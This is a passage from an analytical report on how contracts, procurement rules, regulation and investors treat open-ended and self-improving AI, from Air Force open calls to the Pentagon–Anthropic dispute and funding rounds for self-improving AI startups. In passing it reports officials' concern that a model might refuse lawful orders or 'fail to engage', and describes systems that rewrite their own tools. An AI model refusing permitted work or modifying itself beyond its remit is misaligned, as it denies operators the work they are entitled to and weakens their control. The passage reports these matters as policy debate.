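$$(1-\tau)(v_P-v_F)>c_P-c_F.$$

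For example, suppose a cost-plus contract costs £10,000 more than a fixed-price one but saves £40,000 in disputes if the plans change. The fixed-price contract is then better if the chance of a change is below 25%, and cost-plus is better above that.

Private buyers seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. In Northern California between 1995 and 2000, they negotiated 44% of their non-residential building projects, usually on a cost-plus basis, and put only 18% out to open competitive bidding. They were more likely to negotiate the more complex projects. Public buyers used competitive bidding for 97% of their projects, because the rules favour it as fair and hard to corrupt. Competitive bidding is usually paired with fixed prices, so public buyers commit themselves to a specification even where they should expect to change it. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, by Bajari, Houghton and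 Tadelis, estimated that the costs of adapting highway paving contracts averaged about 10% of the winning bid.

A cost-plus contract lets the buyer revise the goal as it learns more, but the buyer still sets the goal. A buyer that has no idea what to ask for needs a different arrangement.

### Paying people to explore

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asks how to pay someone to try methods that will probably fail. In his model, a worker can succeed or fail in each of two periods, which could be years. The worker can use a method with a known chance of success or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but success in the first period would show that it is the better one.

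Suppose the known method works half the time, while the new one has a 35% chance of always working and otherwise never works. A worker who tries the new method in the first year, and returns to the known one if it fails, can expect 1.025 successes over the two years, compared with 1 for a worker who sticks to the known method. Exploring is slightly better for the employer, but whether it is better for the worker depends on how the worker is paid.

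| How the employer pays | Expected pay, known method | Expected pay, new method first |
|---|---|---|
| £100 for each success | £100 | £102.50 |
| £100 for each success, but the job ends after a first-year failure | £75 | £70 |
| £100 for a success in the second year only | £50 | £67.50 |

If every success earns £100, exploring gains the worker only £2.50, which may not cover the extra effort of learning a new method. The threat of dismissal turns that gain into a loss. Paying only for second-year success raises the gain from exploring to £17.50.

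Manso's best contract for exploration likewise pays nothing for early success, since the known method is more likely to produce it. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may pay for an early failure. The employer must also commit to these terms in advance. A series of short contracts works as well as a long one for routine work, but it makes exploration more expensive to induce, and sometimes impossible. The threat of dismissal discourages exploration, but it can still be useful because it also discourages idleness.

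Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas on 379 people, most of whom ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district. The best strategy was to move to the school and sell a sweeter, cheaper, pink lemonade. Among those paid a share of the profits from every round, 40% finished at the school, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 80% of those paid a share of the profits from the last ten rounds only.

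The fixed-wage group explored a lot but less systematically. Only 55% kept careful records, compared with 82% of those paid for late profits. So a fixed wage may remove a harmful incentive without providing a useful one. When Ederer and Manso told people on the late-profit scheme that poor early results would end the experiment, the share who found the best location fell to 45%. It was 65% when people were compensated for being stopped early.

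Every group's goal was profit, so the experiment shows how to pay people to explore ways to reach a fixed goal. The task also had a best answer that people could find within an hour.

### The Air Force's two kinds of competition

The US Air Force provided a larger test when it ran specified and open competitions side by side. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The competitions were part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which funds early research by small firms. Traditionally, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added open calls, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need. The announcement mentioned "unknown unknowns", an idea close to radical uncertainty.

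Evaluators scored both kinds of proposal on technology, team and commercial potential, and firms won if their total was above a cut-off that depended on the budget. Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. A firm that barely won probably resembles one that barely lost, so a jump in later success at the cut-off is likely to be an effect of the award. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied in 2017–19 and had not previously won an award from the programme. The researchers followed them until January 2023.

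| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | −8.6 points | 16.6% |
| Venture capital | +11.8 points | −0.6 points | 9.2% |
| Patent | +8.9 points | −8.7 points | 11.2% |
| Patent of above-median originality | +7.0 points | −1.4 points | 3.6% |
| More than one further award from the programme | −0.7 points | +9.3 points | 3.1% |

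Military contracts matter most here, because the Air Force cannot use a technology from the programme without a further contract. Only open awards made such contracts more likely. The negative estimates for specified awards are too uncertain to show that these awards do harm, though the one for patents is borderline.

Specified awards did seem to increase a firm's chance of winning more awards from the same programme, which Howell and colleagues call lock-in. Policymakers worry about firms that live on research awards without selling a product or seeking larger military contracts. By 2020, nearly all applicants to the open calls had won no Air Force award in the previous three years, compared with about 60% of applicants to specified competitions in 2019. But the open calls were only in their third year, so they had had little time to produce repeat winners of their own.

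The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Open awards did 20 points better than specified ones on military contracts, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 39 points. A larger sample of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003 gives a more precise estimate of 9.4 points. In a March 2023 version of the paper, Howell and colleagues put the effect of open awards at 9.8 points for military contracts and only 6 for venture capital. In the same version, they estimated that one more open competition would bring the Air Force about $700,000 more in net benefits than an equivalent specified one.

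### Whether openness or the applicants made the difference

The regression discontinuity compares winners and losers of the same competition, so it can't rule out that open calls attract firms that are better at using an award. For example, 9.7% of applicants to open calls already had venture capital, compared with 2.3% of applicants to specified competitions.

Howell and colleagues first checked whether the young or small firms that the open calls were meant to attract explained the results, and found that they did not. The advantage of open awards in winning military contracts was clearest among older and larger firms, although the advantage in raising venture capital was clearest among younger ones.

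Next, they compared specified competitions with one another. They used the wording of the proposals to measure how varied the ideas in each competition were, and treated the most varied third as less specific. The effect of winning on a firm's patenting was about 7 points greater in these competitions than in tightly specified ones. The effect on military contracts was 6 points greater, but this difference was only weakly significant and became insignificant once they controlled for firms' age, size and technology.

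The most convincing test covered 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before an open one. Winning the open award raised their chance of a military contract by 16.4 percentage points, or 15.1 after similar adjustments. The effect on venture capital was smaller and not significant after adjustment. The 2023 version also compares the open calls with two other reformed programmes that attracted similar firms but still ran specified competitions. The open calls had larger effects than either programme.

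These tests make it unlikely that selection explains everything, but Howell and colleagues calculate that, on the most cautious assumptions, unobserved differences between firms could account for about half of the gap in military contracts and venture capital.

The two programmes differed in award size and length as well as openness. An open award was worth about $50,000 over three months, and a specified one $150,000 over nine. The smaller sum makes the success of open awards more impressive, but a short project may suit a firm that already has a product. The main sample included only six open competitions, compared with 328 specified ones. Jason Rathje, a co-author, worked for the Air Force.

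Another weakness is that the outcomes are measured for the firm, not for the technology it proposed. Howell and colleagues give the example of Aevum, which designs rockets that launch from drones. It won an open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. Two months is a short time for a $50,000 study to lead to a launch contract, so the firm may already have been close to getting one.

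Open calls may also work best where firms know something the buyer doesn't. Howell and colleagues think the Air Force gained because firms brought it civilian technologies it hadn't known about or hadn't seen a use for. In line with this, they found larger effects among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry. But a buyer with an unusual need, such as a coating for one type of aircraft, may not get what it needs unless it describes it.

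### Research grants with long and short horizons

Open awards gave firms a choice of project but only three months to work on it. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied grants that gave scientists both freedom and time. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds biologists for five years and usually renews the funding at least once. It chooses people instead of projects, so scientists can drop an idea that isn't working. The first review is lenient, and those who lose their funding get two more years of support while they look for other funding.

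The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, lasted three to five years and paid for a particular project with defined results. Reviewers were much less forgiving of failure when they considered renewal. In 1980 the agency's reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The incentives favoured taking this advice, since his funding would end if he had no strong data in time. He knew this but put almost all his effort into the plan anyway. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

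Azoulay and colleagues compared changes over time in the work of Hughes scientists and of publicly funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Hughes group. According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), a blog, the study followed 73 Hughes scientists funded in 1993–95 until 2006.

Hughes funding increased the number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The scientists also moved into newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited their work. They published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than any they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of riskier research, but total output rose by about the same percentage, so flops made up roughly the same share of papers as before. The move into newer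 topics is better evidence that the scientists explored more.

Hughes scientists also submit only their five best papers for renewal, although they publish 29 on average in their first five years. Because failures hardly count, a scientist with five excellent papers and 24 failures can do better than one with 29 respectable papers, which directly rewards exploration.

The study can't separate the effect of these rules from that of the institute's other support, including money, prestige and detailed advice. The institute also didn't assign funding at random, and it may be good at spotting scientists who are about to do their best work.

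### From open calls to open-ended AI

Open calls may produce more innovation without producing more open-ended AI, because they only change who chooses the project. For example, Anduril, a military technology company founded in 2017, sells systems for particular military missions, though Howell and colleagues report that its first US government contract was an open award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts from the Air Force, the Navy and Special Operations Command. In 2024 the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build a new type of drone aircraft, in a programme worth $6 billion.

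Open calls may even discourage open-ended products. They still require a specification, though the seller writes it instead of the buyer. The Air Force scored each proposal on its commercial potential and gave the winners three months to show that a product was feasible and that some part of the Air Force might want it. A firm offering a drone that finds submarines can do this more easily than a firm offering a system whose future output nobody can predict.

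A specified contract can also be used to buy open-ended AI. For example, a drug company could sign one for a system that keeps proposing new kinds of molecule, and pay for it by the year.

If any part of an open call is open-ended, it is probably the process as a whole rather than the individual products. With the winning proposals as the artifacts and the Air Force as the observer, the process meets Hughes and colleagues' definition if later proposals keep surprising Air Force staff and earlier ones help them understand what comes next. This holds even if every product is narrow. The greater originality of the patents is a hint of novelty, but nobody has tested whether the process is learnable, meaning whether earlier proposals help staff understand later ones.

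Holmstrom and Milgrom's result applies more directly to AI. A buyer can't write a test for a change it hasn't thought of, so a developer paid by test scores has little reason to prepare for one. The buyer can avoid this problem by basing some of the payment on later performance. For example, a bank could base part of the fee for a fraud detector on its accuracy against next year's scams, without having to describe them in advance. The developer could earn that money with an open-ended system or with a narrow one that it retrains every month, since the contract rewards adaptation by any method.

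Uncertain buyers also have a reason to prefer general-purpose systems. Changing a building's plans takes new labour and materials, while changing what a language model does may take only new instructions. Suppose this cuts the loss from a change of plan in the earlier example from £40,000 to £8,000. A cost-plus contract would then never be worth its extra £10,000, and the buyer could accept a fixed price without knowing exactly what it will need. This advantage comes from the system's breadth and depends on the system doing what the buyer asks.

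The Hughes grants come closest to funding an open-ended process, because Hughes specifies no project and judges researchers by their best work. An AI laboratory could treat a research system in much the same way, by giving it a long-term budget and ignoring most of its failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine already does something similar by keeping agents that score worse than their parents. The same terms wouldn't suit a finished product, because a hospital has to consider a diagnostic system's errors as well as its five best diagnoses.

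## What governments ask for when they fund and buy AI

Governments buy AI products, fund AI research and regulate what companies may sell. In the past two years, the US military has bought AI that can do many different tasks on a very large scale. Civilian buying rules and product regulation mostly favour AI with a function that the seller states and someone can check. Governments fund open-ended AI mainly through research budgets, where the sums are usually smaller.

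### General-purpose models for any lawful use

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing future models. Hegseth issued two other memoranda the same day; according to the law firm Holland & Knight, one reorganised the department's main data platform and the other put its innovation offices under a single chief technology officer.

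The strategy tells programme managers to design systems that let the department swap one company's component for another's at commercial speed. The department can then cope with a changing world without an open-ended system. If a better model comes out in March, the department installs it in April, and neither model has to change itself.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to run AI on its classified networks (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Oracle joined later the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agreements cover "lawful operational use" and do not name a particular task. Reflection had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot, so the Pentagon was counting on abilities that nobody outside the company could test.

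The department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, gives staff general-purpose models for everyday work. In its first five months, more than 1.3 million people used it and set up hundreds of thousands of agents. The number of users reached almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the platform at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A September report put the number of users in one week at more than 2 million, about two-thirds of the three million personnel Hegseth wanted to reach (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

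These numbers show that one kind of product can spread through a huge organisation, but they don't measure how much good it does. Hegseth ordered officials to base future funding of AI projects mainly on measures of use and of "mission impact". Use is much easier to count. If officials come to rely on it, they will have the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, and will favour tools that people open often over those that are important but rarely needed.

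Even when the military may use a model for anything lawful, it doesn't necessarily let the model act alone. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* describes agents that help defend and attack computer networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that a person was still checking all their work. His staff watch how an agent does on each task, retrain it if necessary, and only then decide whether it can do that task unsupervised.

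### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic is missing from the May list because it would not accept the "any lawful use" terms in full. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

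In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

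On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the first law was about sabotage by an adversary. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

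The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and that the federal appeals court in Washington decided this required no bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the court ruled 2–1 on 25 September. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not been thinking of a US company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

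Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Unless the September ruling is overturned, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it.

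Some of the evidence in California bears on open-endedness. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had warned that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic added new data. Anthropic replied that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot alter it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government offered nothing to rebut this. Only the supplier of a model with fixed weights can give this answer. Michael's worry would be reasonable for a system that kept acquiring abilities after delivery, even if its supplier had no access to it.

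### Why unforeseen uses call for wide permission

Michael argues for "all lawful use" on the grounds that future uses of AI are too uncertain to list in advance. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* and Pirate Wires (2026) report his account of the talks. He gave Anthropic examples of weapons that have to act faster than people can, such as a defence against a hypersonic missile 90 seconds away, or a laser that shoots down a swarm of drones over a base where troops are asleep. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception for each. He answered that he couldn't know every exception a department of three million people would need, or predict what it would use AI for over the next 20 years.

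Anthropic disputes part of this. In Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, a spokesman said every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defence. He called it "patently false" that Amodei had wanted officials to ask permission before intercepting missiles.

Whoever is right about the talks, negotiating exceptions is a burden for a buyer with many unpredictable uses. If the department's staff think of 1,000 new uses a year and 1% need an exception, the department will have ten negotiations a year. If each takes three months, as Michael says his own talks did, two or three uses will be on hold at any given time. The supplier also gains bargaining power once its model is part of the buyer's systems. Michael told Fortune (2026) that Claude had become "deeply embedded" in the department, and that he wanted every supplier on identical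 terms for redundancy. Bajari and Tadelis's theory also favours contracts that are cheap to adapt when plans are likely to change.

This argument is strong against a list of permitted uses but weaker against a short list of prohibited ones. A contract that prohibits only two things still allows nearly every use that nobody has thought of. The difficulty is in deciding what the prohibitions cover, such as whether the anti-drone laser counts as lethal autonomous warfare, but better definitions might settle many of those cases.

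If the Pentagon can't say what it will use a model for, that is also a reason for caution, because it can't test the model for those uses and the developer may know more about where the model fails. "Any lawful use" terms leave the buyer to judge where the model is reliable enough to use, which suits a buyer that has good testers and is bound by laws that have kept up with the technology.

However, these terms give wide permission to the people using the model. Michael wanted a model that would do anything lawful an officer asked, and his main complaint was that Claude might refuse. A system that chose its own aims could also refuse, and would be harder to predict. These terms therefore favour a broad system with a fixed goal of following instructions.

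### Documents, targets and deadlines

Civilian agencies buy many of the same models under rules from the White House budget office. Its director issued the first of two memoranda, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, Vought, 2025), in April 2025. The memorandum excludes national security systems. According to the OECD, it applies to purchases advertised from 30 September 2025 and requires contracts to include performance monitoring. Digital Policy Alert says agencies must also write clear and specific requirements, partly to avoid depending on one supplier.

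The memorandum "strongly encourage[s]" agencies to buy by performance, as the legal publisher JD Supra explains, and recommends two kinds of document for this. A statement of objectives gives the agency's aims and lets bidders propose how to reach them. A performance work statement describes the measurable results the supplier must deliver. For example, a benefits office might require a system to answer routine letters within two days and make mistakes in fewer than 1% of them. Both documents leave the method to the supplier, who could use a narrow model, a general-purpose one or even an open-ended search. But the office decides what counts as success, so a system that explored other tasks instead of answering letters would fail.

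The second memorandum, M-26-04, concerns what language models say. In December 2025, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to put two principles into new contracts. Models must be truthful when people ask for facts, and must not slant their answers towards an ideology. The seller has to provide at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
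- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more, such as the results of the seller's own bias tests. It should also make the relevant requirements "material" to the contract, so that it can end the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the rules to them too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

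The Pentagon turned these rules into contract templates in a memo dated 20 October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, one attachment helps officials choose which documents to demand, another lists what bidders must submit, and the third has wording for the statement of work. MeriTalk reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its model's output seems to break the principles. Officials can adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase.

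Within fifteen business days, the supplier of a fixed model can rerun the disputed prompt, look for the cause and propose a change to the model's instructions. If the model has kept learning from its users, it may no longer give the disputed answer, and the supplier would need a copy saved on the day of that answer to investigate. The summary of the model would also go out of date as the model learned. Vought asks agencies to consider requiring new disclosures whenever a seller adds AI features, which would be hard to do for a system that changes every hour rather than twice a year.

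These rules check paperwork more than behaviour. Hickok (2026) objects that M-26-04 lets sellers evaluate themselves and leaves existing contracts with little scrutiny. If she is right, the rules favour companies that are good at producing documents, whatever kind of system they sell. Lyskawa (2026) reports that the templates' broad wording could also lead officials to apply them unevenly and deter smaller contractors new to defence work, the firms that the Air Force's open calls attracted.

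### Stated purposes in medicine and in Europe

Regulators of products sold to the public usually begin by asking what a product is for. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration determines this "intended use" mainly from the maker's claims, such as those on the label and in advertising. Most makers then get clearance by showing that their device is as safe and effective as one already on sale for the same intended use. A major change to that use requires a new application.

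A narrow claim is much easier to prove than a broad one. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and makes a screening decision without a doctor. In its maker's trial of 900 patients, the program correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without. Nobody could run an equivalent trial of a program claimed to answer any medical question, because no sample of patients would cover every question.

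But the same rule can favour breadth, because it depends on what the maker claims. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant and makes no medical claims for it can usually avoid the device regulation that a narrow medical product has to meet, even if doctors ask the assistant about their patients every day.

Since 2022, US law has let makers change an authorised medical device without a new application if they follow a plan that the Food and Drug Administration approved in advance. A plan could cover retraining retinal-imaging software on photographs from a new camera, for example. But because the plan has to describe the changes and how the maker will test them, it can't cover abilities that the maker can't yet describe, which are the kind an open-ended system is supposed to produce.

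The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives a similar role to "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act treats some purposes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system is accurate and robust enough for its purpose and that people can oversee it. If an employer ranks job applicants with a system sold for drafting letters, the employer can become the provider in law and take on these duties.

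The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, because they have no single purpose to test. Their developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations pose systemic risks, so their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The EU therefore accepts general-purpose models, but asks for a stated purpose once someone builds one into a high-risk product.

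Open-ended systems fit this scheme badly. The Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start don't trigger a new assessment, but unplanned ones may. If a system began ranking job applicants on its own, it would be hard to say whose "intended purpose" that was. These problems don't arise for systems developed and used solely for scientific research, because the Act exempts them.

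### American bills on liability and self-improvement

Congress may go further than either set of rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law, that would create a regulator for the most advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

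Liability of this kind would probably burden open-ended systems most. An insurer can estimate how often a system that reads invoices will misread one. It has much less information for estimating risk if nobody can list today what the system will be doing next year, so it will charge a high premium or refuse cover. The rule would also apply to general-purpose agents that follow instructions, since they can harm third parties by accident, and this would give developers a reason to restrict what those agents can do.

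Other bills target AI that improves itself. A November 2026 article in Reason describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. The ban's effect on open-ended research would depend on how it defines such AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own tools but never changes its underlying language models, so the wording might determine whether it is legal.

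### Public money for novelty

Research agencies can fund systems that regulators would not yet approve and departments would not buy. The best-known examples are from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. Its Lifelong Learning Machines programme (L2M), launched in 2017, funded systems that keep learning while in use. Its SAIL-ON programme, announced in 2019, dealt with novelty in open worlds. DARPA gave the example of a chess game in which the board grows, or the aim changes from checkmate to capturing pawns, without the player being told.

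In SAIL-ON, one group of researchers invented changes and another built agents that had to notice and cope with them. The groups were separate because testing agents on surprises they had practised on would show very little about how they handle unfamiliar ones. Lehman and colleagues complained that work on recognising novelty leaves open how a system should respond, and SAIL-ON at least tested both recognition and response.

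One example of the results is the agent in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski et al., 2023), which balances a pole on a moving cart. It uses a model of the physics to predict what each action will do, then compares the prediction with what happens. If the two differ too much, it searches through possible changes to the model until the predictions fit again. It adapted very quickly to one class of changes, and people could read the changes it had made to its model. But the designers had decided which parts of the model it could alter, and its goal of balancing the pole stayed fixed.

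Researchers in L2M had to work out how to measure success. Baker and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, proposed a set of measures and applied them to five systems. They asked whether learning new tasks damaged old skills, whether old skills helped with new tasks, and how each system compared with one trained on a single task. They found that protecting old skills can make new ones harder to learn, and that systems that learn from few examples may be less robust.

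Neither programme asked for systems that choose their own final goals, but some newer projects come closer. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has chosen 12 projects from 245 proposals to build "AI scientists", which form hypotheses, run experiments and decide what to try next. In China, the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence presented a simulated child called Tong Tong in 2024. The institute says the system sets its own tasks, such as straightening a crooked picture, according to built-in values. Like the small language model that proposed its own programming jobs, it chooses tasks within a purpose that people gave it.

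The European Innovation Council's Pathfinder Open scheme had about €142 million in 2025 for early work on almost any technology researchers propose. It is an open call in the same sense as the Air Force competitions, and a team can use the money to build a very narrow device.

ARIA's grants are worth about £500,000 each for nine months, so the 12 grants total around £6 million, or $8 million. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, and Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the same ceiling. ARIA's total is about 1% of the four ceilings combined. The comparison is rough, because the Pentagon may spend less than the ceilings and ARIA is a small agency in a smaller country. Research budgets can also be large. In 2018 DARPA announced more than $2 billion for AI over several years, though this covered many programmes unrelated to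 open-endedness.

The Pentagon also buys AI on a much smaller scale. Agile Defense (2026) announced a one-year prototype contract, initially worth $2 million, to develop AI agents for the department's office work and assess how useful they are in practice. Its initial value is about three times that of one ARIA grant, and the agents have to fit into work the department already does.

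## What investors and customers pay for

Most companies buy AI for much the same reason the Pentagon bought its office agents: to help with work they already do. These customers pay for a result now, such as an answered letter or a corrected program. Investors buy shares in an AI company, often before it has a product, because those shares may one day be worth far more. This difference affects how much uncertainty each group will accept.

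### Why investors can welcome uncertainty

Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, but their possible gains have no fixed limit. If a company's final value minus its debts is $V$, its shareholders together receive $\max(V,0)$.

Suppose one start-up is certain to end up worth $10 million, while another has an even chance of being worth $100 million or of owing $80 million that it can't pay. Both are worth $10 million on average. But the second is worth an average of $50 million to its shareholders, because its creditors bear the loss.

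Start-ups usually can't borrow that much, so the size of the possible gain tends to matter more. Suppose a venture capital fund can invest $10 million in a scheduling tool with an 80% chance of returning $20 million, or in a research company with a 2% chance of returning $1 billion. Either returns nothing if it fails. The scheduling tool returns $16 million on average and the research company $20 million. A fund that backed 50 such research companies would have about a 64% chance of at least one success if their outcomes were independent. If they all depend on the same idea, they may all fail together.

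This is a reason to favour uncertain projects with large possible gains, but such projects need not be open-ended. A company testing a single cancer drug may have similar odds and a very narrow aim.

### Money for self-improving and open-ended AI

Recursive, whose system set three benchmark records in June 2026, is the clearest case of investors explicitly paying for open-endedness. In May it raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes its promise of AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". The company was four months old, with fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). GV, which co-led the investment, expects Recursive's system to find its own limitations, write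 its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. However, GV gains if others believe this, and the benchmarks in Recursive's first results were written by other people, not by its system.

Much of the money is going to computing. In July, Amazon (2026) announced a multi-year, $410 million agreement for Recursive to run its research on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. That is nearly two-thirds of what Recursive raised. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, puts the staff at about 25, so the deal is worth about $16 million per employee. Exploring many lines of research at once needs a lot of computing, which may appeal to investors who sell it. Nvidia and AMD, which make AI chips, both backed Recursive.

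In October, Recursive released Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido* (2026) reports that a small team made it in under four months and that Recursive credits its automated research system with almost every part of the design. Recursive published Flint's scores on three standard coding tests, including 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Investors paid for open-ended research, which five months later had produced a specialised model that competes on fixed tests.

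Ineffable Intelligence raised even more, $1.1 billion, in what Fortune (2026) calls the largest seed investment (a company's first major fundraising) ever in Europe. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded the company to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a statement from its lawyers, Cooley. The round valued the company at $5.1 billion including the new money, so the investors received about 22% of it. They could have invested without thinking the plan would probably work. If Ineffable became worth $1 trillion, their share would be worth about $216 billion, so they would break even on average with a 0.5% chance of that and a 99.5% chance of losing everything. This calculation ignores later share sales, which would shrink their stake, and what they could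 have earned elsewhere.

In *Our Seed Round* (2026), Dean announced in December that Discovery Loop, which he and three other Google veterans founded in August, had raised $1.2 billion. Its 43 employees have run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents try to improve the company's models and infrastructure. Dean also writes that the team is at least ten times as productive per person as anything it has seen elsewhere. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) points out that he gives no data to support this and no product launch date.

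Discovery Loop describes its system as self-improving, which is different from open-ended. POET kept producing new agents and terrains without rewriting its own code. A program that keeps tuning itself to sort parcels faster is improving itself, but it has less left to discover as it nears the fastest possible time. Noeri, a start-up with $110 million in funding, sells self-improvement mainly as a way to specialise. Its system studies a company's data and adjusts the instructions, tools and models for a particular task, then sends every change to a person for approval.

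*半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that more than $3 billion was invested in self-improving AI over about six months. It describes investors as buying into the next stage of AI while the price is low. Governments have invested too. Britain's sovereign AI fund backed Ineffable, and a Shanghai state fund backed three Chinese companies in the field.

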